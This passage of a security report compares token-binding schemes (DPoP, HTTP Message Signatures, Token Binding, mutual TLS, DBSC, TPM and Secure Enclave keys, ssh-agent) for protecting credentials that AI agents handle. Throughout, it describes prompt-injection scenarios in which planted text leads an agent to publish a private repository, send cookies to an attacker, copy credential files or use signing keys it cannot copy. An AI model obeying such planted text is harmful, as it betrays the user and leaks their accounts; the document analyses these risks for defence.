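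Within that time, a server can prevent replays by storing each proof's `jti` and refusing repeats. Fett and colleagues consider this very strong protection when servers enforce it strictly, but it isn't always practical. A large service may spread its requests over many machines, and unless they share their lists, one machine can accept a proof that another has already accepted. The server also has to limit the length of the identifiers or store hashes of them, so that an attacker cannot fill its memory.

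A replay must use the same token, method and address as the original request. The harm depends on the API. Repeating a request to read a file might reveal its contents, while repeating a payment could send the money twice if the bank has no other check for duplicates.

### Proofs made in advance

The client sets the time in `iat` and can set it in the future. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs in advance on a bank computer and copies them to another machine, to use later outside the bank's audit controls. The employee doesn't need to extract the private key. The server can then verify only that the sender has a proof, and the sender may have no access to the key.

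Like this employee, an agent that follows planted text may be able to get proofs signed without being able to copy the key.

The `ath` claim limits the damage because nobody can calculate the hash of a token that doesn't exist yet, so proofs made in advance work only with access tokens that already exist. Proofs for renewing a token have no `ath`, so an attacker with a stolen refresh token and a supply of these proofs could obtain new access tokens. But the attacker couldn't use the new tokens, because each would need a proof containing its hash and signed with the original key. Fett and colleagues therefore advise servers that rely on `ath` alone to issue short-lived access tokens.

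Nonces, which are unpredictable values supplied by the server, are a stronger countermeasure. A client normally gets its first nonce when the server refuses a request and includes the nonce in the refusal. The client then signs a new proof containing the nonce and tries again. From then on, the server must reject any proof from that client that lacks a recently issued nonce. If a server changes its nonce every five minutes and accepts only the current one, stolen proofs work for at most five minutes.

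The extra refusal adds delay, so servers can include the next nonce in a successful response instead. Nonces are optional in DPoP, so a service can support the standard and still accept proofs made in advance. Nonces also don't help while an attacker can get the client to sign proofs, because the client will include the current nonce in them.

### What a DPoP proof leaves unsigned

A DPoP proof covers a request's method and most of its address, but not the query, which is the part after the question mark. Requests for one month and for ten years of bank transactions may differ only in the query. The proof also leaves out the general headers and the body, where a client would usually put the amount and recipient of a payment.

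How precisely the signature identifies the requested action therefore depends on the API. Some APIs use a separate address for each kind of action. Others, including many that use the query language GraphQL, receive every operation as a `POST` to a single address, so the signed method and address are the same whether a request reads a record or deletes it.

Fett and colleagues deliberately left these parts out because proxies and software libraries often rewrite parts of a request without changing its meaning, which would invalidate a signature over the original text. The standard requires HTTPS and relies on it to stop others from altering the rest of the request on its way to the server.

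However, HTTPS protects a request only between the two ends of one connection. Many companies run gateways that decrypt incoming traffic and pass it on, and a compromised gateway could change a payment's body without invalidating the proof. An attacker who has captured a recent proof could also send it with a different body, unless the server tracks `jti` values. The standard allows developers to add information to the proof, such as a hash of the body, but it doesn't define a format for this, so the client and server would have to agree on one.

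### HTTP Message Signatures

*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines a more flexible way to sign a request. The client chooses which parts to cover, writes them out in a fixed format, signs the result and sends the signature with a list of the parts. The server rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The signature remains valid after many of the changes that proxies make, because the format ignores harmless differences such as header order.

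The client signs the body indirectly, by putting a hash of it in the `Content-Digest` header and signing that header. The server has to compare the hash with the body it received, since otherwise an attacker could change the body without invalidating the signature.

| | DPoP | HTTP Message Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Always covered | Covered if selected |
| Address without query | Always covered | Covered if selected |
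| Query | Not covered | Covered if selected |
| Body | Not covered | Covered through a signed hash |
| Access token | Covered through a signed hash | Covered if the client signs the header that carries it |
| Other headers | Not covered | Covered if selected |
| Tying the key to an OAuth token | Defined in the standard | Left to other specifications |

This flexibility is risky because an attacker can change anything the signature doesn't cover. In the extreme case, a signature that covers nothing would be valid on any request. Backman and colleagues therefore advise services to require signatures over as much of the message as possible, and to trust only the signed parts. They make an exception for headers that proxies are expected to change, because signing those would cause legitimate requests to fail.

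Captured signatures are a problem here, as in DPoP, and the remedies are similar. The client can include a creation time, an expiry time and a single-use nonce, and the server can request a new signature over a nonce it chooses.

For agents that use OAuth, the main obstacle is listed in the last row of the table. Weeden and Ho, who edited a white paper for the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, knew of no public specification for using these signatures with sender-constrained OAuth tokens. They thought widespread adoption for this purpose was unlikely without one. A company that controls both the client and the API could still set its own rules.

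### Why a signed request may not be what the user wanted

Proof of possession does not stop the attack described earlier, in which a bug report leads an agent to make a private code repository public. Even if the client signs the whole request, including the body, the attacker's request passes every check, as it should, because the developer's own client sent it and nobody altered it on the way.

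Signing more of the request cannot fix this, because the request contains no evidence of what the user wanted. The client's software signs whatever the agent sends, so the signature is valid whether the user asked for the request or planted text caused it. To tell the difference, the service would need evidence that doesn't come through the agent, such as the user's confirmation on a screen the agent cannot control.

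Fett and colleagues discuss a similar problem in browsers, where an attacker's script running in a web page can use the page's key to sign requests. They conclude that, apart from keeping the script out, there is probably no feasible defence at the level where DPoP works, and they place the problem outside the standard's scope. Keeping an attacker's text away from an agent is usually harder than keeping a script out of a web page.

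Signing the whole request can still help after an incident. If the service keeps the signed requests, investigators can see exactly what the client asked for and which key signed it, though they would need the agent's own records to find out why the client made the request.

### Adoption by identity providers and APIs

Several companies that sell login and authorization services support DPoP. Okta's *A leap forward in token security* announced support in June 2023, three months before the standard was final. IBM's *Demonstration of proof-of-possession* describes IBM Verify's support, which also began while DPoP was a draft. According to Curity's *DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession)*, the Curity Identity Server at first used DPoP only to protect its own login API but has supported all types of client since version 11.4. Auth0's *Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP)* explains how to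 bind both access and refresh tokens.

Resource servers have to check the proofs, and common software can now do this. Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens* documents support in Spring Security, a widely used framework for Java servers. Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity service, already uses DPoP for personal data. Its *Demonstration of Proof of Possession (DPoP)* explains that an application needs a new proof when it requests a person's details, and that the server compares the proof's key with the one bound to the token.

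Regulation has probably helped adoption in banking. Weeden and Ho report that many national open-banking schemes require the FAPI profiles, a stricter set of rules for using OAuth. The current version, FAPI 2.0, requires sender-constrained tokens and recommends DPoP where mutual TLS is unavailable.

At least one vendor now presents DPoP as a protection for AI agents. Ping Identity's *Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) in the AuthPlayground* describes an agent that retrieves customer information for other agents, using its own authority instead of a user's. Its access token might leak from memory, appear in a log or reach another program by mistake. DPoP suits these cases because the token is exposed without the key.

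A product that supports DPoP may still issue tokens that aren't bound to a key. The client has to request a bound token, and the API has to check the proof. The standard has a setting that requires DPoP for a particular client, but it is off by default.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data, also leaves the choice to server operators. Developers who build MCP servers in the programming language Go can declare that a server always requires DPoP-bound tokens, according to documentation republished by Tessl. This setting is off by default too. According to Descope's *MCP auth spec*, the protocol's 2026 revision binds a client's registered credentials to the authorization server that issued them. This prevents a client from using its registration at the wrong authorization server but, unlike DPoP, does not require a signature with each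 request.

### Adoption in command-line tools

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses DPoP in a command-line tool that coding agents often run. AWS (2025) introduced the `aws login` command in November 2025 so that developers could log in through a browser instead of creating long-term access keys. The tool receives temporary credentials and a refresh token. According to AWS's *Login credentials provider*, the credentials expire after 15 minutes, and the tool renews them for up to 12 hours before the developer has to log in again.

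DPoP protects credential renewals. The refresh token contains the fingerprint of the client's key, according to AWS's *create_o_auth2_token*, and the client signs a proof each time it requests new credentials. AWS's Ruby code, in Debian's *login_credentials.rb*, includes an identifier, the HTTP method, the URL and the time in each proof, but no nonce.

The 15-minute credentials themselves use an older AWS scheme, Signature Version 4, instead of DPoP. They include a secret key, which the client uses to sign each request. The client sends the signature but not the secret key, so someone who sees a request cannot use it to sign others. But someone who copies the credentials can sign requests from any computer until the credentials expire.

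The command is an improvement on long-term access keys, which work until someone revokes them. A leaked refresh token is useless by itself, and leaked credentials soon expire. However, the tool stores the refresh token, the credentials and the DPoP private key in the same file in the user's home directory. A program that copies this file can renew the credentials elsewhere, and an agent with a shell can often read the file.

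### Where bearer tokens remain the only option

A client cannot add proof of possession to a service that doesn't support it. If the authorization server supports DPoP but some of the APIs do not, the server can bind only the refresh token and issue ordinary bearer access tokens. Fett and colleagues suggest this as a partial measure. It protects the longer-lived refresh token, but a copied access token still works until it expires.

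Even a provider that uses DPoP in one place may use bearer tokens in another. AWS's *CreateOAuth2TokenWithIAM* describes a separate process for applications in AWS's sign-in service. The application signs its token request but receives a bearer token that can last up to an hour.

The implicit grant, an older OAuth method, returns the access token through the browser. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise against it, partly because there is no standard way to bind its tokens to a specific client. A developer can usually solve the problem by switching to the authorization code grant, in which the client requests the token directly and can attach a proof of possession.

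DPoP also works only over HTTP, because the client sends the proof in an HTTP header. Many systems pass messages over other protocols, such as Kafka and MQTT. *EPOP* (2026) proposes a new OAuth profile that would combine the token and the proof of possession in a single envelope, which could travel over these protocols as well as HTTP and MCP. The profile would also work with opaque tokens, which are strings that only the issuer can interpret. As of July 2026 it was an individual draft, so developers cannot yet rely on other companies' products to support it.

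Fixed API keys need a larger change because the client never presents a public key to which the service could bind them. The Anthropic API key and the npm token in the Clinejection case were both of this kind, so Cline could not have bound either to a public key by changing its own software.

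## Binding tokens to a connection or a device

A DPoP client signs every request. Two other designs require less frequent proof that the client has the key, either when it opens an encrypted connection or when it renews a login cookie. Binding tokens to connections failed in browsers but suits servers well. Binding cookies to a device is newer, and Google began adding it to Chrome in early 2026.

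### Token Binding

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. When a browser connects to a site, the two sides agree on secrets that nobody else can calculate. Token Binding used these secrets to tie cookies and OAuth tokens to a key on the user's computer. Three standards, RFC 8471 to 8473, define it, and Popov, Nystroem and colleagues (2018), in *Token Binding over HTTP*, cover its use on the web:

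1. The browser creates a key pair for the site and agrees with the server, while opening the connection, to use Token Binding.
2. The browser signs a value that both sides derive from the connection's secrets. It sends the signature and its public key in a request header.
3. When the user logs in, the server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the cookie.
4. On each later connection, the browser signs a new value with the same key. The server checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint in the cookie.

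A thief with only the cookie cannot produce the signature. Copying an old signature doesn't help either, because the signed value is different on every connection. Token Binding therefore doesn't need the timestamps that DPoP uses against replays.

Two months before the standards were final, *Intent to Remove* (Harper, 2018) proposed deleting the feature from Chrome. It had been an experimental option for more than two years and had never been on by default. Chrome's stable version attempted to use it in fewer than 0.01% of HTTPS requests. Chrome's developers decided that the security benefit did not justify the work of maintaining the code and the risk of breaking websites. The benefit looked small partly because they did not then expect Chrome to resist malware on the user's own computer, as Garrett recalls in *Preventing token theft*.

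Chrome's version would not have stopped such malware anyway. Lawrence (2023), who managed networking features for Microsoft's Edge browser, found in *Protecting Auth Tokens* that Chrome had kept the private key in an ordinary file next to the cookies, so a program that could copy the cookies could also copy the key. The AWS tool that stores its DPoP key beside its tokens has the same weakness. The natural place for the key was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that signs with a key without revealing it, but some TPMs were so slow that a page could take dozens of seconds to load.

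Edge kept Token Binding for longer. It stored the keys in a protected area of Windows 10 and used Token Binding only for sites that an administrator had listed. Many web servers never supported it. It also failed wherever a company's proxy decrypted and inspected traffic, because the browser and the server then had separate connections to the proxy. Lawrence notes that these proxies are most common in heavily regulated companies, which also had the most use for Token Binding. Microsoft removed Token Binding from Edge in late 2024.

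### Certificates for servers and managed devices

On most HTTPS connections, only the server presents a certificate, a signed file linking a public key to a name. With mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The OAuth standard RFC 8705 uses this to bind tokens. The client requests a token over a mutual TLS connection, and the authorization server records a hash of the client's certificate with the token. The resource server then accepts the token only from a client that proves it has the private key for that certificate.

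A certificate authority can issue the certificate, or the client can create its own. If the client creates its own, it must first register the certificate or its public key with the authorization server, according to Connect2id's *Token binding explained*.

This works well for a server that calls a few known APIs. Its administrators can install the certificate and replace it before it expires, and users don't have to do anything. Garrett, who has deployed client certificates to people's computers, found them painful to manage. The browser asks the user to choose a certificate, and a wrong choice breaks the login and is hard to fix. A long-lived certificate also lets every site that receives it recognise the same user.

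These problems matter less on a company laptop or in a program that isn't a browser, which includes most coding agents. The service still has to support the standard, and Auth0 was the only large provider Garrett knew of that did.

He also suspects that RFC 8705 does not account for the theft of saved TLS session data. To save time, a client that reconnects to a server can use this data to resume its earlier session without presenting the certificate again. Malware that can steal a token may be able to steal this data too.

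*TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding a token to a single mutual TLS connection. The client signs a value derived from the connection together with a hash of the token, so neither the token nor the signature works on another connection. According to Garrett, the proposal is mainly for agents that use many tools on one person's behalf. Tracking is less of a worry in that case, because the tools are all supposed to be working for the same person. The proposal is an individual draft, and clients would need new software to make the signatures. One signature also covers everything the client sends over the connection, so it gives the service even less information about each request than a DPoP proof does.

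### How DBSC works

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a web protocol that ties a browser session to a key held on the device. Google designed it to counter infostealers, malicious programs that copy login cookies from a browser's files or memory and send them to criminals. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) argues that software alone cannot reliably prevent this copying on any operating system. DBSC therefore makes copied cookies expire quickly, which also helps when a prompt injection leads an agent with shell access to copy the same files.

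W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft standard edited by three Google engineers, defines the protocol. Scott Helme (2026), in *Device Bound Session Credentials*, shows the messages as they appear on Report URI, a website-monitoring service that he helps run. Registration happens just after login:

1. The server accepts the login and returns a session cookie as usual. It adds a header with a random challenge and the address where the browser can register a key.
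2. The browser creates a key pair for this session and keeps the private key in secure hardware if the device has it. It signs the challenge and sends the signature and the public key to the server.
3. The server checks the signature and saves the public key with the session. It returns a short-lived cookie, along with the address for renewing it.

From then on, the browser has to renew the cookie every few minutes:

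4. The browser contacts the renewal address shortly before the cookie expires. If the cookie has already expired when the user opens a page, the browser holds back the page request until it has a new one.
5. The server sends a challenge, which the browser signs and returns.
6. The server checks the signature with the saved public key and issues a new short-lived cookie. The browser then sends any request it was holding.

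The server can send the next challenge in advance, which saves a round trip at the following renewal.

The rest of the website still checks cookies. W3C's technical reviewers objected to having the browser start the renewals and preferred a lower-level design. In the discussion of Chrome's plan to release the feature (Chromestatus, *Intent to Ship*, 2026), Google's Arnar Birgisson replied that a large login system may serve many apps with different owners, who could not all rewrite their code to start renewals themselves. Jeffrey Yasskin summarised the reviewers as predicting that Chrome's design would be easier for Google's current partners to adopt but harder to adapt to later needs.

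According to Ackerman and colleagues, the server receives a new public key for each session, but no device identifier and no statement from the hardware about where the key is stored. This prevents websites from using DBSC to track people. The server can therefore tell that the same key signed each renewal, but not whether that key is in a TPM. The signature does not show what the user or agent is doing on the site, and between renewals the browser sends only the cookie.

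The four methods therefore differ in how much a thief gains from a copied token or cookie:

| Method | When the client proves it has the key | What a copy gives without the key |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP | On every request | Nothing, if the API checks the proof |
| Token Binding | On every connection | Nothing, if the server checks the binding |
| Certificate-bound token | When it opens a connection, except perhaps a resumed one | Nothing, if the API checks the certificate |
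| DBSC | When it renews the cookie | The user's session, until the cookie expires |

### How long a stolen cookie works

In an example by Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome's guide for developers, the site replaces a 30-day login cookie with one that lasts ten minutes. Suppose a user logs in to this site at 9:00 and an attacker gets a copy of the cookie four minutes later:

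| Time | On the user's computer | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The browser registers its key and receives cookie A, valid until 9:10 | Nothing yet |
| 9:04 | An agent follows planted text and sends cookie A to the attacker | Use the account from any computer |
| 9:10 | Cookie A expires, and the browser signs a challenge to get cookie B | Nothing, because the server refuses cookie A and the attacker cannot sign the challenge |
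| 9:20 | Cookie B expires, and the browser renews again | Still nothing |

The attacker can use the stolen cookie for six minutes. In general, a cookie with lifetime *L* stolen at age *a* works for another *L* − *a*. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the cookie's lifetime, the average is *L*/2, which is five minutes here and two and a half minutes for the 300-second cookie in Helme's example. The 30-day cookie would have worked for almost 30 days after the theft.

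The calculation assumes a single theft. If the agent is still following the attacker's text at 9:12, it can send cookie B as well. The W3C draft is not designed to stop an attacker who still has access to the user's device.

Six minutes is also long enough for a program to download a lot of files. If the site lets a logged-in user create an API key without entering a password again, the attacker may be able to create one that outlasts the cookie. Garrett dislikes DBSC for this reason, and thinks the abandoned approach of binding cookies to connections offered stronger security. He still considers DBSC a clear improvement on ordinary cookies. DBSC also has the practical advantage of support in a major browser.

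A site can shorten the window by issuing cookies that expire sooner, but this requires more signatures. Over an eight-hour day, a ten-minute cookie needs about 48 renewals and a five-minute one about 96. DPoP needs far more signatures because it requires one for every request. Garrett points out that a browser reopening several tabs might send hundreds of requests at once, while a TPM is slow and makes one signature at a time.

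### Rollout in Chrome and other browsers

DBSC became available on Windows in Chrome 145, according to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a gradual rollout starting with Chrome 145 on Windows and Chrome 147 on macOS. The gradual rollout may explain why Ackerman and colleagues wrote in April that DBSC became publicly available on Windows in Chrome 146.

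The browser can bind a session only if the website also supports DBSC. Google made DBSC generally available for its Workspace office services on 28 May 2026, for people using Chrome on Windows. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), it is on by default, administrators cannot turn it off, and it also covers personal Google accounts.

Support on macOS has been less consistent. In August, Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials Lands in Chrome on macOS* found that Chrome's source code enabled DBSC by default only on Windows. On a Mac, DBSC depended on a setting that Google was sending to some users. Helme's Mac was in a control group for which Google had switched off key creation in Chrome.

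In early November, Malte Ubl, the chief technology officer of the web-hosting company Vercel, said that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported DBSC, according to Zorz's (2026) report on Vercel's own rollout, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*. Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (updated in October 2026), says that Microsoft lists DBSC in Edge 147, so it is unclear whether Edge supports it. Apple has announced no plans to support DBSC in Safari, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has taken a negative position on it.

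Even a site that offers DBSC to everyone will have many ordinary sessions. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) reports that 67.7% of the site's active sessions were using DBSC three weeks after it became available at every login on 1 September. The share could be quite different elsewhere, because Report URI's users are mostly developers and security professionals. Adding DBSC took Helme's team almost four months. Other developers may need less time as common software adds support. For example, *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core* (Lock, 2026) describes an experimental package for Microsoft's web framework.

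There is little public evidence of how much theft DBSC prevents. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions, after Google used an early version for about a year. They give no figure and don't explain how Google identified thefts or which sessions it used for comparison. One would expect the design to reduce theft, but thieves may also have moved to accounts without the protection, in which case total theft would have fallen by less. Google's control groups on macOS could support a better comparison, if it publishes the results.

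### Falling back to an ordinary cookie

A browser that doesn't support DBSC ignores the registration header, and the site goes on using an ordinary cookie, so a site can adopt DBSC without locking anyone out. But a request from such a browser may look the same as one from a thief who has copied the cookies of a protected session. The server can reliably tell them apart only by checking its own record of whether the session has a registered key.

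Chrome sometimes skips a renewal even when the session has a key. Rubery's guide lists several causes, including a renewal address that Chrome can't reach and a TPM that is too busy. Under the W3C draft, the browser then sends a header giving the reason. A site shouldn't treat this header as proof, because any program can send it.

To handle such failures, Rubery suggests that a site keep a long-lived cookie alongside the short-lived one. If only the long-lived cookie arrives, it means the user has probably logged in and the renewal has failed. The site should still require the short-lived cookie for anything sensitive. Otherwise, a thief who copied the long-lived cookie could use it for the full 30 days.

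Another option is to store keys in software, which would support more browsers. Vercel is working on this, though Ubl concedes it is less secure, and Google is considering it for devices without secure hardware. Helme decided against it because his code would treat a key that malware can copy as if it were safe in hardware.

### Deployment faults at Report URI

Helme also published a list of the faults his team found while deploying DBSC, two of which silently turned protected sessions back into ordinary bearer sessions.

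The first fault came from how Report URI stored session data. Immediately after login, the browser registers its key while loading the user's account page. The server kept all of a session's data in one record, which each request read at the start and wrote back in full at the end. If the account page request read the record before registration and wrote it back afterwards, it erased the new key. The server then found no key for the session and treated the browser as one that didn't support DBSC. The logs still showed a successful registration because the key was erased only after registration had succeeded. Helme's team fixed the fault by storing the key in its own record.

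The second fault occurred when the server could not read a saved key. Its code returned the same result as when no key existed, so the server again accepted the ordinary cookie. An attacker could not cause this from outside, but an update that changed the storage format could. The server now treats an unreadable key as an error and refuses the request.

Some sessions never became protected. When a user logged in through a company's single sign-on page, Chrome treated the registration request as coming from another website and left out the session cookie. The server rejected the request, and Chrome did not try again. Report URI now waits to offer registration until the user opens the next page on its site.

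Other faults logged out legitimate users. In one case, the browser sent an ordinary request 205 milliseconds into a renewal that took 1,235 milliseconds. The request carried the old cookie, the only one the browser had, so the server treated it as stolen and ended the session. The developers had rarely seen this on their own machines, where a renewal takes only a few milliseconds. The server now accepts the previous cookie until its original expiry time, so renewing early does not reduce how long a thief can use a stolen copy.

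A similar problem arose when the browser signed a challenge that the server had already replaced. The server treated this as an attack, even though it had already verified the signature, which showed that the browser had the right key. It now sends a new challenge instead.

These are one company's experiences, but many web frameworks store sessions the same way, so other sites could easily make the first mistake. Users complain about the logouts, but nobody complains when a session loses its protection. An operator can check for lost protection by copying a test session's cookies to another computer and confirming that the server refuses them once the short-lived cookie has expired.

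### Browser agents and command-line agents

A browser agent usually works in a browser where the user is already logged in. If that browser and the website both support DBSC, a cookie that leaks through the agent soon becomes useless. But DBSC doesn't restrict what the agent does in the browser itself. If planted text on a page leads the agent to forward the user's private messages, the browser attaches a valid cookie to the request, renewing the cookie first if necessary.

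The effect of DBSC also depends on where the agent's browser runs. Many agents use a separate browser on a rented Linux computer, where Chrome did not enable DBSC by default as of August, so their sessions are probably not bound to the device. Some users give such an agent access to an account by copying cookies from their own browser. With DBSC, the copied cookies stop working within minutes, because the server cannot distinguish the agent's browser from a thief's. The user would have to log in separately in the agent's browser, but could then end that session without logging themselves out.

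DBSC covers much less of what a command-line agent can reach. The W3C draft allows only one type of credential, the cookie, and the browser ends the session if a server lists any other. DBSC therefore does not protect access tokens in environment variables, API keys or SSH keys. An agent with a shell may be able to copy the browser's cookie files, and DBSC limits the value of those copies, but it does not make the credential files in the same home directory any harder to use.

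Logging in to a command-line tool through a browser session protected by DBSC does not protect the tool's own credentials. The `aws login` command, for example, stores its credentials in a file, and DBSC would not stop someone from using them if the file leaked. Vercel is therefore adding DBSC to its website and DPoP to its command-line tool.

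## Keeping keys in hardware

DPoP and DBSC protect a token only while nobody else can obtain the private key. AWS's command-line tool, for example, keeps its DPoP key in a file that other programs can copy. Hardware can prevent this by creating the key inside a protected component and doing all the signing there. But an AI agent often runs on the computer that contains the hardware, and it may still be able to use a key it can't copy.

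### How hardware protects a key

The main options on personal computers are a TPM (which most Windows PCs have), Apple's Secure Enclave, and a FIDO security key (a small device that usually plugs into a USB port). All three work in roughly the same way. A program asks the hardware to create a key pair and receives the public key. When the program needs a signature, it sends the data to the hardware, which signs it and returns the signature.

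A TPM can be a separate chip or part of a larger one. Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM* calls it passive, meaning it receives commands and returns responses. Windows can use a key in the TPM without copying it into the computer's main memory, where malware could read it. If a program makes the key non-exportable, no command will release it.

A TPM has little storage. According to *Trusted by Design*, a set of TROOPERS conference slides, the TPM encrypts each new key and gives the encrypted key to the computer to store. The computer loads it back into the TPM when a program needs a signature. A thief can copy the encrypted key but can't use it on any other machine.

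The Secure Enclave is a key manager isolated from a device's main processor. It encrypts keys for storage elsewhere, and only the enclave that created a key can use it. According to Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave*, the enclave supports only one type of key and cannot import existing ones. A developer therefore can't move an old SSH key into it, and has to create a new key and register it with each server.

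Many FIDO security keys save space by holding a single secret instead of every private key, according to the specification for these devices from OpenSSH, which makes the most widely used SSH software. They recalculate each private key from this secret and a "key handle", a piece of data that the computer stores and that is useless without the device.

### What encrypted files and keychains leave exposed

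A passphrase protects an SSH key file from someone who has only the file, but SSH software has to decrypt the key into memory to use it. Operating systems provide keychains, which are encrypted stores for passwords and keys, but these have the same weakness. Apple notes that an app must briefly copy a keychain key into memory as plain text, so an attacker who compromises the app might get the key.

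Some keychains don't separate one program from another. The standard Windows method protects stored data from other users of the computer, but not from malicious programs running as the logged-in user (Google, 2024). An AI agent's commands normally run as that user.

Google therefore added a check to Chrome on Windows. A service with system privileges identifies the program asking for Chrome's cookies and decrypts them only for Chrome. Google expected that malware could get around this by gaining system privileges or by injecting code into Chrome. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection* reports that malware has since defeated the check.

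Keychains can hold any kind of secret, but hardware helps most with secrets that never need to leave it. That excludes bearer tokens such as API keys and session cookies. A client has to send these in full, so even if the hardware encrypts the stored copy, it has to release the plain text each time. Hardware can protect a token properly only when the service also requires a signature from a key kept in the hardware, as DPoP allows.

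### What "hardware-backed" can mean

Vendors often describe a key as "hardware-backed", which usually means that nobody can copy it. A buyer can't tell from the term which programs can use the key or whether a person has to approve each use.

| Where the key is | Can someone copy it? | Which programs can get a signature? | Does a person have to act each time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key file with a passphrase | Yes | Any program with the file and the passphrase | Only to enter the passphrase |
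| TPM on Windows | No, if it is non-exportable | Usually any program the user runs | Only if the key requires a PIN |
| Secure Enclave on a Mac | No | Any program that gets the encrypted key, which the keychain can limit to certain apps | Only if the developer requires Touch ID or a passcode |
| Android Keystore, in secure hardware | No | The app that created the key | Only if the developer requires it, for each use or for a set period |
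| FIDO security key used for SSH | No | Programs that have the key handle and can reach the device | Usually, by touching the device |

The "No" entries assume that the hardware created the key. A TPM can also import a key, and although it won't make further copies, the original may still exist in a file.

A service can't determine from a signature whether the key is in hardware, but it can request attestation, a signed statement about where the key came from. Microsoft describes how a manufacturer can put a special key in each TPM and certify it, which lets a service distinguish a real TPM from malware imitating one. OpenSSH can save similar evidence when a user sets up a security key, but doesn't by default, because the evidence can reveal the device's manufacturer and batch.

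Attestation matters most when a client registers its key. The W3C draft of DBSC warns that an attacker who controls the browser at that moment can register a key outside the TPM, or one in the attacker's own TPM. Attestation would expose the first substitution but not the second, because that key is in a TPM. To detect the second, a service would also need to know which TPM belongs to the user, and DBSC is designed to withhold that information.

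### Whether the system can tell an agent from other programs

On Windows, a program running as the user can generally use the user's TPM keys. According to the W3C draft, malware on the device will probably still be able to get signatures. Weeden and Ho give a similar warning. A command from an AI agent has the same access as one from the user.

A Mac can be more selective about which apps can access a keychain item. Its older keychain attaches a list of trusted apps to each item, as Apple's *Access Control Lists* describes. Its newer keychain checks an app's entitlements, which are permissions written into the app's signed code. Developers have to use the newer keychain to store a Secure Enclave key, according to Apple's *TN3137*.

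Command-line tools fit this system badly because Apple requires a profile file to authorise the entitlements, and an ordinary command-line tool has nowhere to put one. *How to share a keychain item between a mac os app*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, recommends wrapping the tool in a package that resembles an app. Coding agents rely heavily on command-line tools, so this protection is hardest to apply to the programs they use most.

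A developer can avoid the extra work by saving the encrypted key in a file. But the Secure Enclave doesn't check which program supplies the key. In *Secure Enclave Cryptokit*, another thread on the forum, an Apple engineer first said he believed each key was tied to the app that created it. A developer then reported that a different program could use the key, even one with no code signature. The engineer passed a key between two apps on iOS 26.4.2, got the same result and corrected himself. An AI agent that can read the file may therefore be able to use the key on that computer, though it can't use the key on another one.

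Android gives each key to a single app. According to Google's *Android Keystore system*, a separate system process does the signing, so an attacker who takes over the app might use its keys but can't extract them. An attacker who takes over the operating system might use every app's keys, but keys in secure hardware stay on the phone. The most common such hardware is a protected mode of the main processor, and *KeyDroid* (2025) notes that this protection fails if that mode is compromised.

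Checking the program's identity is not enough when an agent can start the permitted program. If a company lets only its deployment tool use a certain key, an AI agent can run the tool, and the request will pass the check because it comes from the tool. The check is still worth having because it stops a script that the agent has downloaded from using the key directly. The attacker can then do only what the deployment tool allows, though that may be quite a lot.

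### SSH agents as signing oracles

An SSH agent is a helper program that holds a user's SSH keys. SSH agents existed long before AI agents and don't involve AI. OpenSSH's version, ssh-agent, saves the user from typing a passphrase for every connection, as Edge (2022) explains. Miller, in *SSH agent restriction*, describes how it works:

1. The user enters the passphrase once, and ssh-agent keeps the unlocked key in memory.
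2. An SSH program connects to a server, and the two sides agree on an identifier for the connection.
3. The SSH program sends ssh-agent a login request that includes the identifier. It does this through a socket, a channel between programs on the same computer.
4. ssh-agent signs the request and returns the signature.
5. The SSH program sends the signature to the server, which checks it with the user's public key.

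The private key stays in ssh-agent. The signature works only for that connection, so an attacker can't collect signatures in advance, as the bank employee in the DPoP example could. But ssh-agent can't determine whether the user or an AI agent started the SSH program. This makes it a signing oracle, a component that signs what a permitted caller sends without information about why. A program that can reach the socket can normally log in as the user to any server that accepts the key.

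When ssh-agent passes requests to a hardware device, the key stays out of the computer's memory, but programs can still get signatures through the same socket. An attacker who relies on the socket can't start new logins after losing access to it, whereas a stolen copy of a key file works until someone removes the public key from every server.

A feature called agent forwarding extends the socket to a remote computer, so programs there can use the ssh-agent on the user's laptop. Miller reports that attackers frequently exploit this, because anyone who controls the remote computer gets full use of the keys. An AI agent on a remote development server could use them in the same way. Miller instead recommends a setting that routes the connection through the remote computer without giving it access to ssh-agent.

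A sandbox can protect the keys by blocking an AI agent's access to the socket. OpenSSH used to put its sockets in `/tmp`, a shared folder for temporary files that a sandboxed program may be allowed to use. OpenSSH's *Release 10.1* (2025) moved them to a folder in the user's home directory, so that giving a program access to `/tmp` doesn't accidentally let it use the keys. The change doesn't help if the sandbox lets the program use sockets in the home directory.

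### What a touch proves

A user can set ssh-agent to ask for confirmation each time a program tries to use a key. Miller says that people seldom use this option and that attackers can trick those who do. The pop-up, as he described it in 2022, did not name the server, so an attacker could send a request when the user was likely to be connecting somewhere anyway. An AI agent makes this timing easy, because a user who has just asked it to upload code expects a confirmation pop-up.

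A security key that requires a touch is harder to bypass because software on the computer can't press the button. An AI agent therefore can't log in when nobody is at the desk. The device includes a "user present" flag in the data it signs, and the server can check the flag.

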